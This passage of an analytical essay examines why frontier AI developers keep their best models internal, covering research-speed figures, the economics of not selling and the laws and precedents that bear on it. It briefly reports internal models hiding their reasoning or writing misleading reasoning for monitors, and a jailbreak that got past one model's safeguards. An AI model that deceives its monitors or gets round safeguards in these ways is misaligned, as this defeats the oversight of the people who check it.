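| GPT-6.1 Astra | Never sold; GPT-6.2 Astra on sale since 17 November | At least 1.6 months to the sale of its successor |
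| Mathematics model | Unreleased at last report, on 24 November | 3 months so far |
| Model 2 | No release reported | 3.5 months so far |
| Research version of Claude | No release reported | Nearly 4 months so far |

The models that went on sale did so within about a month of their first known use. Even if staff had them for several months before that use, the delay would be similar to the six months OpenAI reported spending on safety work before releasing GPT-4. The date for Argon's general sale comes from Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*, and the date for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

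The unreleased models may give their owners a longer lead than public rankings suggest. If open-weight models trail the best models on sale by four months, and those trail the best internal models by three or four, open-weight developers are seven or eight months behind. But the last three figures in the table only show how long the models have stayed off the market, which may be longer than they stayed ahead. By November, for example, Anthropic was selling Fable 5.2, which may have equalled or passed Model 2. Rivals at the frontier also have unreleased models, so comparing one developer's internal model with another's product exaggerates the lead.

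The table also includes only cases that became public. A developer could have used a better model for months without disclosing it.

### Safety, scarce chips, publicity or a lead

Some models stay unreleased for ordinary reasons. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* reports that Google had planned to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in 2026 but moved on to Gemini 4. Anthropic's explanation for Model 2 also describes ordinary research. Both cases can be explained without a fear of misuse or a plan to hold rivals back.

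Altman suggested that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview for publicity. In April he accused it of marketing based on fear, and compared it to a company that announces it has built a bomb and then sells shelters to selected customers. His company, OpenAI, competes with Anthropic, so he had an interest in saying so. OpenAI's own mathematics advisers had a similar worry about developers in general, and urged them not to turn mathematical results into marketing exercises.

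A shortage of computing power could also keep a model off the market. Ten of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed mentioned the trade-off between using chips for research and using them to serve customers. Anthropic was so short of capacity in the third quarter that it bought some at very high prices. But a developer short of chips could still sell its best model at a high price or with strict limits on use, then widen access as new chips arrived. A shortage would therefore be a poor explanation for refusing to sell at any price.

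A shortage of chips does not explain the cases of Argon and the mathematics model well. Google launched Argon at a fifth of the price of GPT-6 Astra, which a company short of chips would have little reason to do. OpenAI said that the average result from its mathematics model took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a product it already sells. The model's Navier–Stokes result took far more. ClawBeat reports that about 10,000 copies of the model worked for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of millions of dollars. If the cost was $5 million, each copy cost less than $6 an hour to run, which many companies and universities could afford. OpenAI might still lack the chips to serve very many customers at once.

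A developer withholding a model to protect its lead would try to keep it away from rivals, but Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to Google, which trains competing models. This is evidence against a commercial motive, though not very strong evidence, because Google also owns part of Anthropic and supplies it with chips. Anthropic could also have protected its lead by contractually forbidding Google from distilling the model.

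When the stated danger is that a model ignores its instructions or escapes from its test environment, that danger exists inside the company too, so whether a developer restricts its own use of the model is useful evidence of its motives. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI later also paused training and testing of its most capable models, which it said came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A developer that cared only about its lead would have tried to avoid that disadvantage.

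Heavy internal use is weaker evidence of a developer's motive for withholding a system when the stated danger is misuse by outsiders. Google could reasonably trust its employees with Argon before it trusted strangers, and a developer protecting its lead would also limit use to its employees. Anthropic's use of Model 2 fits either motive. Whatever the reason for withholding a system, the developer's staff have a tool that rivals lack.

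When a developer lifts a restriction is another clue to its motive. A developer withholding a model for safety should release it once its safeguards work. One protecting a lead would do best to release it when a rival starts selling something equally good, because from then on it loses sales without denying anyone the technology. OpenAI matched Mythos Preview at hacking in April, but Arab News reports that Anthropic was still restricting the model at the end of September, which fits a safety motive better. A restriction that ended when a rival released an equally good model would be hard to interpret, though, because the safety argument for withholding can also weaken once anyone who wants to misuse such a model can buy the rival's.

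Anthropic may have expected its lead to last much longer than it did. Axios reported that Logan Graham, who runs the team that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, said in April that other companies would need six to 18 months to match Mythos Preview. He gave this as a reason to warn the security industry. OpenAI caught up in less than a month. General Groves similarly overestimated the American lead in atomic bombs.

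A developer protecting its lead would also say as little as possible about a withheld model, because rivals work harder once they know something can be done. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, OpenAI heard a rumour on 1 September that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million reward. It then set its own model to work on all the open ones. When it announced its Navier–Stokes solution a week later, its rivals learned in turn what was possible. Such announcements make more sense as publicity or ordinary scientific publication than as part of a plan to protect a lead.

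When a developer publishes results without the model, it is hard for outsiders to judge how good the model is, because mathematicians who check a proof still can't check how much human help went into it. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT said people should treat claims about solving problems with a single agent as unverified until others could repeat the work with the model.

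### The debate inside OpenAI and Anthropic

The internal debate that Mills reported for Axios on 24 November 2026 was about whether to keep training new models as well as whether to sell. Some of her sources wanted companies to stop training them altogether, while others thought researchers could still learn to control them. Her sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning, or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Employees also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

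One proposal was for companies to keep their best models internal and let outsiders benefit from them only through products for business, science and mathematics. Kantrowitz recommended something similar for commercial reasons. The proposal would not satisfy everyone worried about safety because, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, some researchers think even internal testing and use are risky.

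OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. It also said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. In their replies, neither company promised to keep frontier models internal or ruled it out.

Mills doesn't name her sources or say how many of them favoured each option. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* points out that the report includes no response from executives to the charge about profits. People who speak to a reporter about their fears may be more worried than their colleagues. The report is good evidence that some employees want to keep future models internal, but not that most do.

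The claim that Anthropic and OpenAI have better models than they sell is easier to accept, because both companies have said so. Anthropic disclosed Model 2, and OpenAI announced its mathematics model.

Critics suspect the companies of exaggerating the danger to shut out competitors, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026). If so, the companies would gain more from rules that restrict everybody than from keeping their own models internal, because a developer that is alone in withholding its models loses sales to rivals. It is harder to suspect the anonymous employees of this motive, since some of them wanted their own companies to stop training new models.

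### Altman's opposition to hoarding

Altman has repeatedly opposed keeping powerful AI in a few hands. In August he said that it would be "very, very bad" for a single company or government to control AI, according to News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026). In an October interview with POLITICO, he called it unacceptable for one San Francisco laboratory to control the technology and hand out its benefits, as summarised in 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman专访* (2026). He described this as Anthropic's approach, but that is a rival's description, and Anthropic sells its models widely.

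His objection has always allowed for temporary restrictions. In April he said that OpenAI would have to release some very dangerous models differently, although it would lean towards wide access. In June, when the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, he agreed but told employees he did not want this to become the long-term arrangement, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

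In the POLITICO interview, Altman also said that OpenAI's best unreleased model was far stronger than any Chinese company's best. So OpenAI was withholding a model while its chief executive argued against hoarding. Withholding it is consistent with his argument if OpenAI eventually sells that model or a better one, as it did after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. His argument would be harder to reconcile with OpenAI's conduct if the mathematics model stayed internal for years while OpenAI used it to build others.

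Altman has commercial reasons to act on his principles. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and OpenAI needs their money to pay for its computing contracts. His statements are therefore weak evidence of what he would do if OpenAI no longer needed customers.

### What researchers expected in 2025

Field and colleagues did their interviews before any of these models became public knowledge. They invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed to take part. Seven of them worked at frontier developers and four had done so before. Nine were academics, and the other five came from large technology companies, a startup and non-profit organisations. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

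The interviewers asked what developers would do with AI systems that could "meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models". Of the twenty people who gave a clear answer, ten expected developers to keep such systems internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers, including three who said it would depend on the company. "Internal" generally meant that the public could not buy the model, though a government might still get access.

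The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, with 17 of the 25 expecting companies or governments to increasingly reserve such systems for themselves. The difference may come from the abstract's looser wording, which could cover someone who expected developers to sell weaker versions and keep the best ones, even if that person was not among the ten.

| Reason | Interviews that mentioned it |
|---|---|
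| **For keeping the model internal** | |
| Selling it would help competitors | 12 |
| Chips are scarce | 10 |
| Others could copy or misuse it | 6 |
| **For selling it** | |
| Developers need revenue and investment | 10 |
| The government would intervene | 7 |
| The company's business model or culture favours openness | 6 |
| Outside customers would find more valuable uses | 4 |
| The knowledge would leak anyway | 3 |

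The reason these researchers mentioned most often for keeping a model internal was that releasing it would help competitors, but no developer publicly gave that reason for withholding a model in 2026. Developers may be hiding a commercial motive behind a safety argument. It is also possible that the researchers were thinking of more capable systems than those of 2026, or that they underestimated how much trouble developers would have controlling their models.

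The figures are too rough to show how common each expectation is. Even if the 20 people who answered clearly had been a random sample, the true share expecting internal use could be anywhere from about a quarter to three-quarters. But the researchers found many participants through personal connections or through papers on AI that improves itself, and most of the people they invited didn't take part. The researchers also used Claude to sort the answers into groups. The reasons people gave are more useful than the percentages.

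The people with mixed views have come closest to describing what happened in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic kept some of their best models to themselves and sold others that were also useful for research. For instance, Alpöge's collaborator on the fluid problem was an academic who extensively used commercial versions of Claude and OpenAI's Codex.

### Two arguments about what comes next

Stix and colleagues argue in a 2025 report for Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, that the incentive to keep models internal will grow. Each better model speeds up research on the next, they say, and revenue from customers may not keep pace. That is a good argument for using the best model internally, but a developer can do so and still sell access. The argument also assumes that research keeps getting faster as the models improve. If progress came to depend mainly on buying more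 chips, revenue would become more important.

*AI 2027*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025, describes how such a policy might develop. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds a model called Agent-2 and keeps it internal from January 2027. It tells the public that the model is too dangerous to release, but it mainly wants to use the model for research. By July its American rivals are selling models nearly as good as the one OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain then releases a smaller version of a newer model and keeps its best ones internal.

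In that story, the danger and the commercial advantage are both real, so outsiders can't tell the company's motive from its statement. But Kokotajlo and his colleagues chose what OpenBrain would do, so its behaviour is their reasoned expectation, not evidence of how real companies behave. The incentives that Stix and colleagues describe are also reasoned expectations rather than evidence.

OpenAI's sale of GPT-6.2 Astra is a small real-world test of both arguments. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), it was the first model OpenAI released to the public that was rated "high" for its ability to speed up AI development. If such a model were already worth more inside the company than on sale, OpenAI would have had reason to keep it. Instead, it sold access for $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than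 it had charged for GPT-6 Astra. The sale is weaker evidence if OpenAI's researchers were already using a better model.

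## What a developer gains by using its models internally

If OpenAI had kept GPT-6.2 Astra to itself instead of selling it, the company would have needed other gains to make up for the lost sales. These could have been faster research, chips freed from serving customers, or profits from its own use of the model. Only gains that selling the model would have prevented count as benefits of withholding it.

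### How much AI speeds up research

Most of the figures come from the developers themselves. The first four rows of the table are from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The fifth is from a September report by Anthropic, covered in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, and the last is from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. An agent is an AI model that carries out a multi-step task on its own.

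| Measure | Earlier | Later | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's merged code written by Claude | Low single digits, before February 2025 | More than 80%, May 2026 | Software that traces who wrote each line |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times as much, second quarter of 2026 | Count of lines |
| Staff output with AI, compared with none | No figure | 4 times, March 2026 | Median guess in a poll of 130 research staff |
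| Speed-up of a small model's training code | About 3 times, May 2025 | About 52 times, April 2026 | The same test for each new Claude model |
| Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 | Ratings of internal work records |
| Research tasks of 4–8 hours that OpenAI's agents finish alone | 13%, March 2026 | 35%, October 2026 | Estimates from records of agent use |

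Anthropic calls the eightfold rise in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it counts lines regardless of their value. It thinks its staff's guess of a fourfold gain is also somewhat high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. The result on training code depends on how much the starting code could be improved, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the same code four times as fast, so Claude is clearly very good at this kind of work.

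The 26% figure uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). Claude "leads" at level 4, where it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. It hadn't reached level 5 in any area Anthropic measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that developers have no standard method for such measurements, and that letting AI judge AI's work is itself risky. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', which may soon let them check more of this.

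In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI claimed to have built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An AI classifier estimated the agents' success rate using a random 2% of conversations from January to July, according to a LessWrong discussion of the paper. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to step in at least once.

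Agents are also much better at some jobs than others. In the later report, they succeeded alone in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs, 35% when launching them, and 25% when writing code for the systems that serve models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

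The strongest outside evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and had deep access to Anthropic when investigating it. Mowshowitz summarises METR's report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thinks AI's contribution to the research probably explains most of the acceleration. If AI accounts for at least half of a doubling in speed, it made progress at least 1.5 times as fast. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had also estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

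The industry as a whole shows no such acceleration. The best public models have gained a steady 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capabilities index since September 2024. In simulations for *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Epoch AI could reliably detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months, so a doubling across the industry since October 2025 should have been visible well before the end of 2026. OpenAI has gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the index, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is only 17% faster than Epoch AI's trend for the best public models.

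Anthropic may have sped up more than its rivals. It moved from behind OpenAI and Google to the front during this period, so its trend could be steeper than the industry's. METR also counted unreleased models, and Mowshowitz concedes that the public ones alone could show just a single jump followed by the old pace. Counting unreleased models can exaggerate a speed-up if the earlier part of the trend uses public release dates. Suppose a developer gains 15 points in a year, measured between public releases. If the last model is instead dated from its first internal use, three months before release, the same gain appears to take nine months and the pace rises to 20 points a year.

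In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam thinks the common forecasts are much too high. He argues from internal OpenAI and Google records that agents handle far shorter tasks than forecasts based on tests predict, and that the gap is growing. He uses little evidence from Anthropic because it has published less detail. A fair reading is that AI has made research at Anthropic perhaps 1.5 to 2 times as fast, and that the gain elsewhere is probably smaller.

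### Why more code doesn't bring equally fast progress

By October, OpenAI's agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, up from 0.5, but nothing in its index suggests that progress became several times as fast. This is because of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that says when a tool speeds up one part of a job, the other parts limit how much sooner the whole job finishes.

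Suppose a research project takes ten weeks. The team spends four weeks writing code, four running experiments on its chips, and two deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the coding takes half a week and the whole project takes 6.5 weeks, so research is about 1.5 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the project would still take six weeks, so research would be less than 1.7 times as fast.

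Anthropic already has this problem. Its engineers now produce code faster than colleagues can review it, and its staff have far more ideas than they can pursue. A professor interviewed by Field and colleagues expected that with full automation "the human will become the bottleneck", and that companies would then try to remove the humans.

To do that, they would need models with good judgement about research. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction and asked several models to suggest a next step. A separate model, which could see how the work turned out, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. For the best model five months earlier, the figure was 51%. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. OpenAI researchers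 say people supplied most of the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although some specialists in the first stage of training developed ideas jointly with the company's coding agent.

OpenAI also asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its people. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, a team that loses 30% of its computing power works at 84% of its old speed. Agents that make up for that loss would make research about 1.2 times as fast. If speed rises in direct proportion to computing power, they would make it 1.4 times as fast. People may not know what they would trade, but these answers imply a much smaller gain than the fourfold increase Anthropic's staff reported in their own output.

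Small gains could still build on each other. Suppose one model takes 12 months to develop, and each later model is 20% harder than the one before. If each new model makes research 10% faster, the next takes 12 × 1.2 ÷ 1.1, or about 13 months, and progress slows. If each makes research 30% faster, the next takes about 11 months and the one after about 10. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public report, so outsiders can't check this.

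### What the freed chips could add

If Anthropic had moved its serving chips to research in the first half of 2026, it would have had 1.51 times as much computing for research and internal use ($8.95 billion instead of $5.93 billion). Research would then have gone about 1.23 times as fast under the square-root rule, or 1.15 times as fast under a cube-root rule.

A developer would quickly find uses for the chips. After OpenAI restricted internal work on GPT-6 Astra in August, the computing power used for experiments with models of that class fell by 59% within a week. Researchers moved about 85% of the freed computing power to other models. This shows that OpenAI had other experiments waiting, but they may have been less valuable than the ones they replaced.

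Chips freed from serving speed up a project more as AI takes over the coding. In the ten-week project, having 1.51 times as many chips might cut the experiments from 4 weeks to 2.65. Without AI, this would shorten the project from 10 weeks to 8.65, a speedup of 1.16 times. With AI writing the code, it would shorten the project from 6.5 weeks to 5.15, a speedup of 1.26 times. If AI also took over the decisions, so that only the experiments took time, the speedup would reach 1.51 times. It couldn't go higher unless serving took a larger share of the chips than it does now.

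A developer can also make this gain only once. Anthropic's spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that rate, a developer that kept selling would have 1.51 times as many research chips within about three and a half months. A developer without sales would have to pay for such growth from savings. Epoch AI also estimates that better methods cut the computing needed to train a model of the same ability about sixfold each year. The freed chips would be worth less than three months of that progress.

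A developer can give its researchers plenty of agents while still selling to customers. At the prices customers pay, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day in October, and the heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000. If we generously assume that OpenAI has 2,000 researchers who average $10,000 a day over 250 working days, their use comes to $5 billion a year, or a tenth of the company's revenue at October's rate. The actual cost to OpenAI is lower, because it spends less on the chips than customers pay for using them.

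That could change quickly. The median researcher's use rose by 62% between September and October. At that rate, internal use would match OpenAI's current sales in about five months, and serving customers would then take many chips away from research. But one month's growth is a poor guide to the next five, and a researcher who already supervises 16 agents may gain little from another.

### Earning money without selling access

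A developer could also earn money by using its model to run other businesses. Anthropic's purchase of Coefficient Bio might eventually make money, but too late to replace revenue from customers. A new drug typically takes around a decade to reach patients, while Anthropic's money would last two to three years without sales.

Claims that developers use their models to trade on financial markets are still only rumours. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem is a more concrete example, though a small one. It probably cost more than the $1 million prize, so the company would lose money even if it won.

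Finished software is a more promising source of income, but the developer would need customers for it. Much of the work AI already does for its owner is also valuable only because the owner has customers. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would have had little reason to do it without API customers.

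Savings on staff could not fill the gap either. Anthropic spends around $6 billion a year on everything other than computing, marketing and partner fees, so it couldn't save more than that even if Claude did every job for free. The withholder in the worked example had to replace about 63% of the research money it lost, which for Anthropic would be about $34 billion a year at October's rate of sales and the margins of the first half of 2026.

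### What a developer would stop learning

Customers also supply information. In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, partly on requests that people had sent to its earlier models. The reinforcement learning used only about 31,000 of these requests. People preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. A developer could pay people to write that many requests, but they might not ask for what real customers want.

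Under their 2025 terms, OpenAI and Anthropic could train on consumers' conversations unless the user opted out, but by default they didn't train on data from businesses or the API. A developer that gave up its business customers would therefore lose a lot of revenue but not much training data. It would lose more data by closing a popular chatbot.

Feedback from users can also mislead. In April 2025, OpenAI updated a ChatGPT model using a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model became excessively flattering. OpenAI's pre-release tests missed the problem, but users noticed it at once, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The ratings had helped cause the problem, but OpenAI might have taken much longer to find it without public use.

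Developers can also find their models' weaknesses through their own use, without needing customers to find them. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and they made more than a billion decisions that month, according to Mint. OpenAI's own researchers need environments built for training and testing models, so the company knows that its agents succeed at this work only 29% of the time.

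Test scores are a poor substitute for outside users when a model is meant for work that the developer's staff don't do. Epoch AI tried Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, even though two of them lead its index.

### How much speed withholding would add

In the worked example, withholding had to make research 1.7 times as fast as it would be if the developer had the same money but sold its models. AI may already have sped up Anthropic's research that much, but Anthropic was selling Claude to the public while using unreleased models such as Model 2 internally. If AI already doubles the research speed of a developer that sells, a developer that withholds would need AI to make its research 3.4 times as fast as it would be without AI. That is above the top of METR's range, even if AI explains the whole acceleration.

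Withholding itself helps mainly by freeing chips, which currently adds a factor of about 1.2 to 1.3. Freeing the staff who prepare models for release might add a little more, while the loss of feedback would subtract something. The total is well short of 1.7. It would be about enough in the easier version of the example, where the rival gains none of the lost customers and withholding needs to add only a factor of 1.2. But the withholder in that example has also lost three-quarters of its research money, so it couldn't afford to keep the chips for long.

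A developer with outside funding can keep its best models to itself, and for such a developer a research speed-up of 1.2 to 1.3 times is a real gain. Withholding a model would also prevent rivals from using it in their own research. Suppose the leader's model doubles research speed, while a rival's slightly older model makes research 1.6 times as fast. The rival would then work 20% more slowly than if it could buy the leader's model, unless another developer sold it one just as good.

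## Whether governments would permit or take over a developer that does not sell

If a developer stopped selling its best model, customers, outside testers and journalists would lose access to it. Governments would then depend mostly on what the developer told them, and the laws that require it to tell them anything are little more than a year old.

### What the law requires for a model nobody can buy

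California's governor signed *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025. New York's counterpart is the RAISE Act, whose amended text appears in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025 and has a voluntary code of practice for developers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares how far these rules cover models that a company uses only internally.

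| Law | What a large developer owes for a model it never sells | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A framework for managing risk, including risk from internal use | The public |
| | A summary of internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months | The state's emergency office |
| | Reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days | The state's emergency office |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same, but with 72 hours to report incidents | The public (framework), the financial regulator (the rest) |
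| | Registration, renewed at least every two years | The public (list of developers) |
| European Union, AI Act and code | A general framework for managing risk, and reports of serious incidents | Regulators |

Both American states define deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so a company that keeps a new model internal never has to publish the report required at deployment.

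A developer without sales could escape most of the other duties too. The framework and the summaries are compulsory only for developers that had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous calendar year, including the revenue of any company that controls them. A laboratory inside Google or Meta would always be covered because of its parent's advertising revenue. Safe Superintelligence probably isn't, since it has no product. If Anthropic stopped selling at the end of 2026, its 2026 revenue would keep it covered through 2027, but it could drop out in January 2028. Neither law defines revenue, so trading profits or interest on savings might count. A developer below the threshold must still report critical incidents, but it can't be fined under either law for failing to do so. California's legislators wanted to spare small companies behind the frontier, but revenue is a poor measure of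 size for a company that chooses not to sell.

The incident rules also leave out some thefts that could shrink a developer's lead. Under both state laws, the theft of a model's parameters is a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or a catastrophe. If a foreign government stole an unreleased model, the developer might not have to file an incident report with the state. The European code covers serious cybersecurity breaches, even for a model that its developer never releases.

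The European rules are harder to interpret. The Act covers an AI system that a developer puts into service "for own use", but exempts systems built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper argue that speeding up work on a commercial model isn't scientific research in this sense, so the Act should cover a developer's internal coding agents. The code requires a detailed report on a model's abilities only when the developer places the model on the market. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* notes that this report must describe how the developer has used the model to build other models. Under a passage in the Act's preamble, a model counts as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A regulator could therefore argue that an internal model needs the report too, but nobody has tested this.

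Regulators can't easily check what they receive. Kwon and Casper point out that the American states get summaries without the underlying test data. Developers must review risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither state law defines the word. Kwon and Casper also note that a 2025 federal bill would let officials demand a developer's code, data and parameters, but officials would first have to know that the developer had a model worth asking about. An employee may be the only person able to tell them. SB 53 protects staff who work on these risks if they report a danger, but the RAISE Act does not.

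These laws do little to threaten a developer's lead. An August 2025 draft of SB 53 would still have required developers to publish their internal-use assessments, according to Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025). Legislators then made the assessments confidential and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a later analysis for the California Legislature. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* recommends telling the public more, such as how much of its internal computing a developer uses for unreleased models. But it acknowledges that such details could alert rivals to a new training run or push them to speed up, and it recommends giving the most sensitive ones only to regulators or trusted outsiders.

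Congress could still replace the state rules. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would originally have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November, one of its sponsors proposed letting stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). At the end of November, the main federal attempts to override state laws still rested on executive action rather than a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so a developer working for the federal government might have to tell California less than one working for itself.

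### Two precedents for state control

The United States has taken a whole technology into public ownership before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the Manhattan Project's plants and laboratories to a new civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The Act made the Commission the owner of all material that could fuel a bomb, and it prohibited patents on inventions useful only for producing that material or making weapons. It also created a category of secret information called restricted data. The government has long held that such information is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a scientist who has never worked for the state.

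Private companies still did much of the work. Under contract, General Electric ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford and Union Carbide ran the uranium plants at Oak Ridge. Congress allowed companies to own reactors from 1954 and nuclear fuel from 1964. A government that took control of AI could similarly leave the engineers in their jobs and decide only who could use the results.

The Act also ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the first bombs. Britain started its own programme. It had experienced people and already knew that a bomb would work, but it still took about six years to test one, in October 1952. An ally cut off from an American AI model might catch up sooner, since it could buy or download a model that was only slightly worse.

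The US government would have to buy an AI developer, because the constitution requires compensation when the state takes private property. In 1946 it had already paid for the plants it was taking over. Investors valued Anthropic alone at $1.4 trillion in October 2026, enough to pay for 11 years of a programme on the scale of Apollo at its peak. The president probably couldn't seize a developer without Congress, either. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because Congress hadn't authorised it.

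Restricting a technology is much cheaper than buying the company that owns it. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency finds that publication would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret, even if the government did not fund it. In peacetime an order lasts up to a year, and the office can renew it repeatedly. The inventor can claim compensation.

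The Act would do little to control a frontier model, because it works through patent applications. Developers mostly keep their training methods as trade secrets, and they wouldn't patent a model's parameters. Congress would have to pass a new law to impose the same kind of secrecy on AI. Both the 1946 and 1951 acts made technology more secret, so neither is a precedent for forcing a developer to share.

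### The order of June 2026

The government could also use export controls, which needed no new law. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale in the second week of June 2026 but limited the stronger Mythos 5 to selected customers. On 12 June it received an export-control directive that banned every foreign national from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic switched both off for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

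The government was concerned about a jailbreak that got round Fable's safeguards to reach the abilities of Mythos. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* that CNN learned Amazon had found it. Anthropic replied that the technique mostly amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other models on sale could do the same. The company had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but outsiders couldn't judge because the directive gave no details. After about two weeks, Commerce let Anthropic supply Mythos to government-approved organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

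AP's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) called the directive the most significant US step so far to restrict access to advanced models. Earlier export controls covered chips and chipmaking tools, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. The government imposed the directive without a hearing or a vote in Congress.

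Keeping the models internal would not have protected Anthropic from the order, because the ban included its own foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on the nationality of their users. A developer that does not sell its models could face the same order. It would have no sales revenue to lose, but its foreign researchers would lose access to the models that were supposed to replace that revenue.

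The government could instead, in principle, force a monopolist to sell. In 1956, AT&T settled an antitrust case partly by agreeing to license its existing patents without royalties, with few exceptions. But American law generally lets a company choose its customers, and a court would first have to find that the developer had abused its monopoly. That could take years, and a lead in AI might not last that long.

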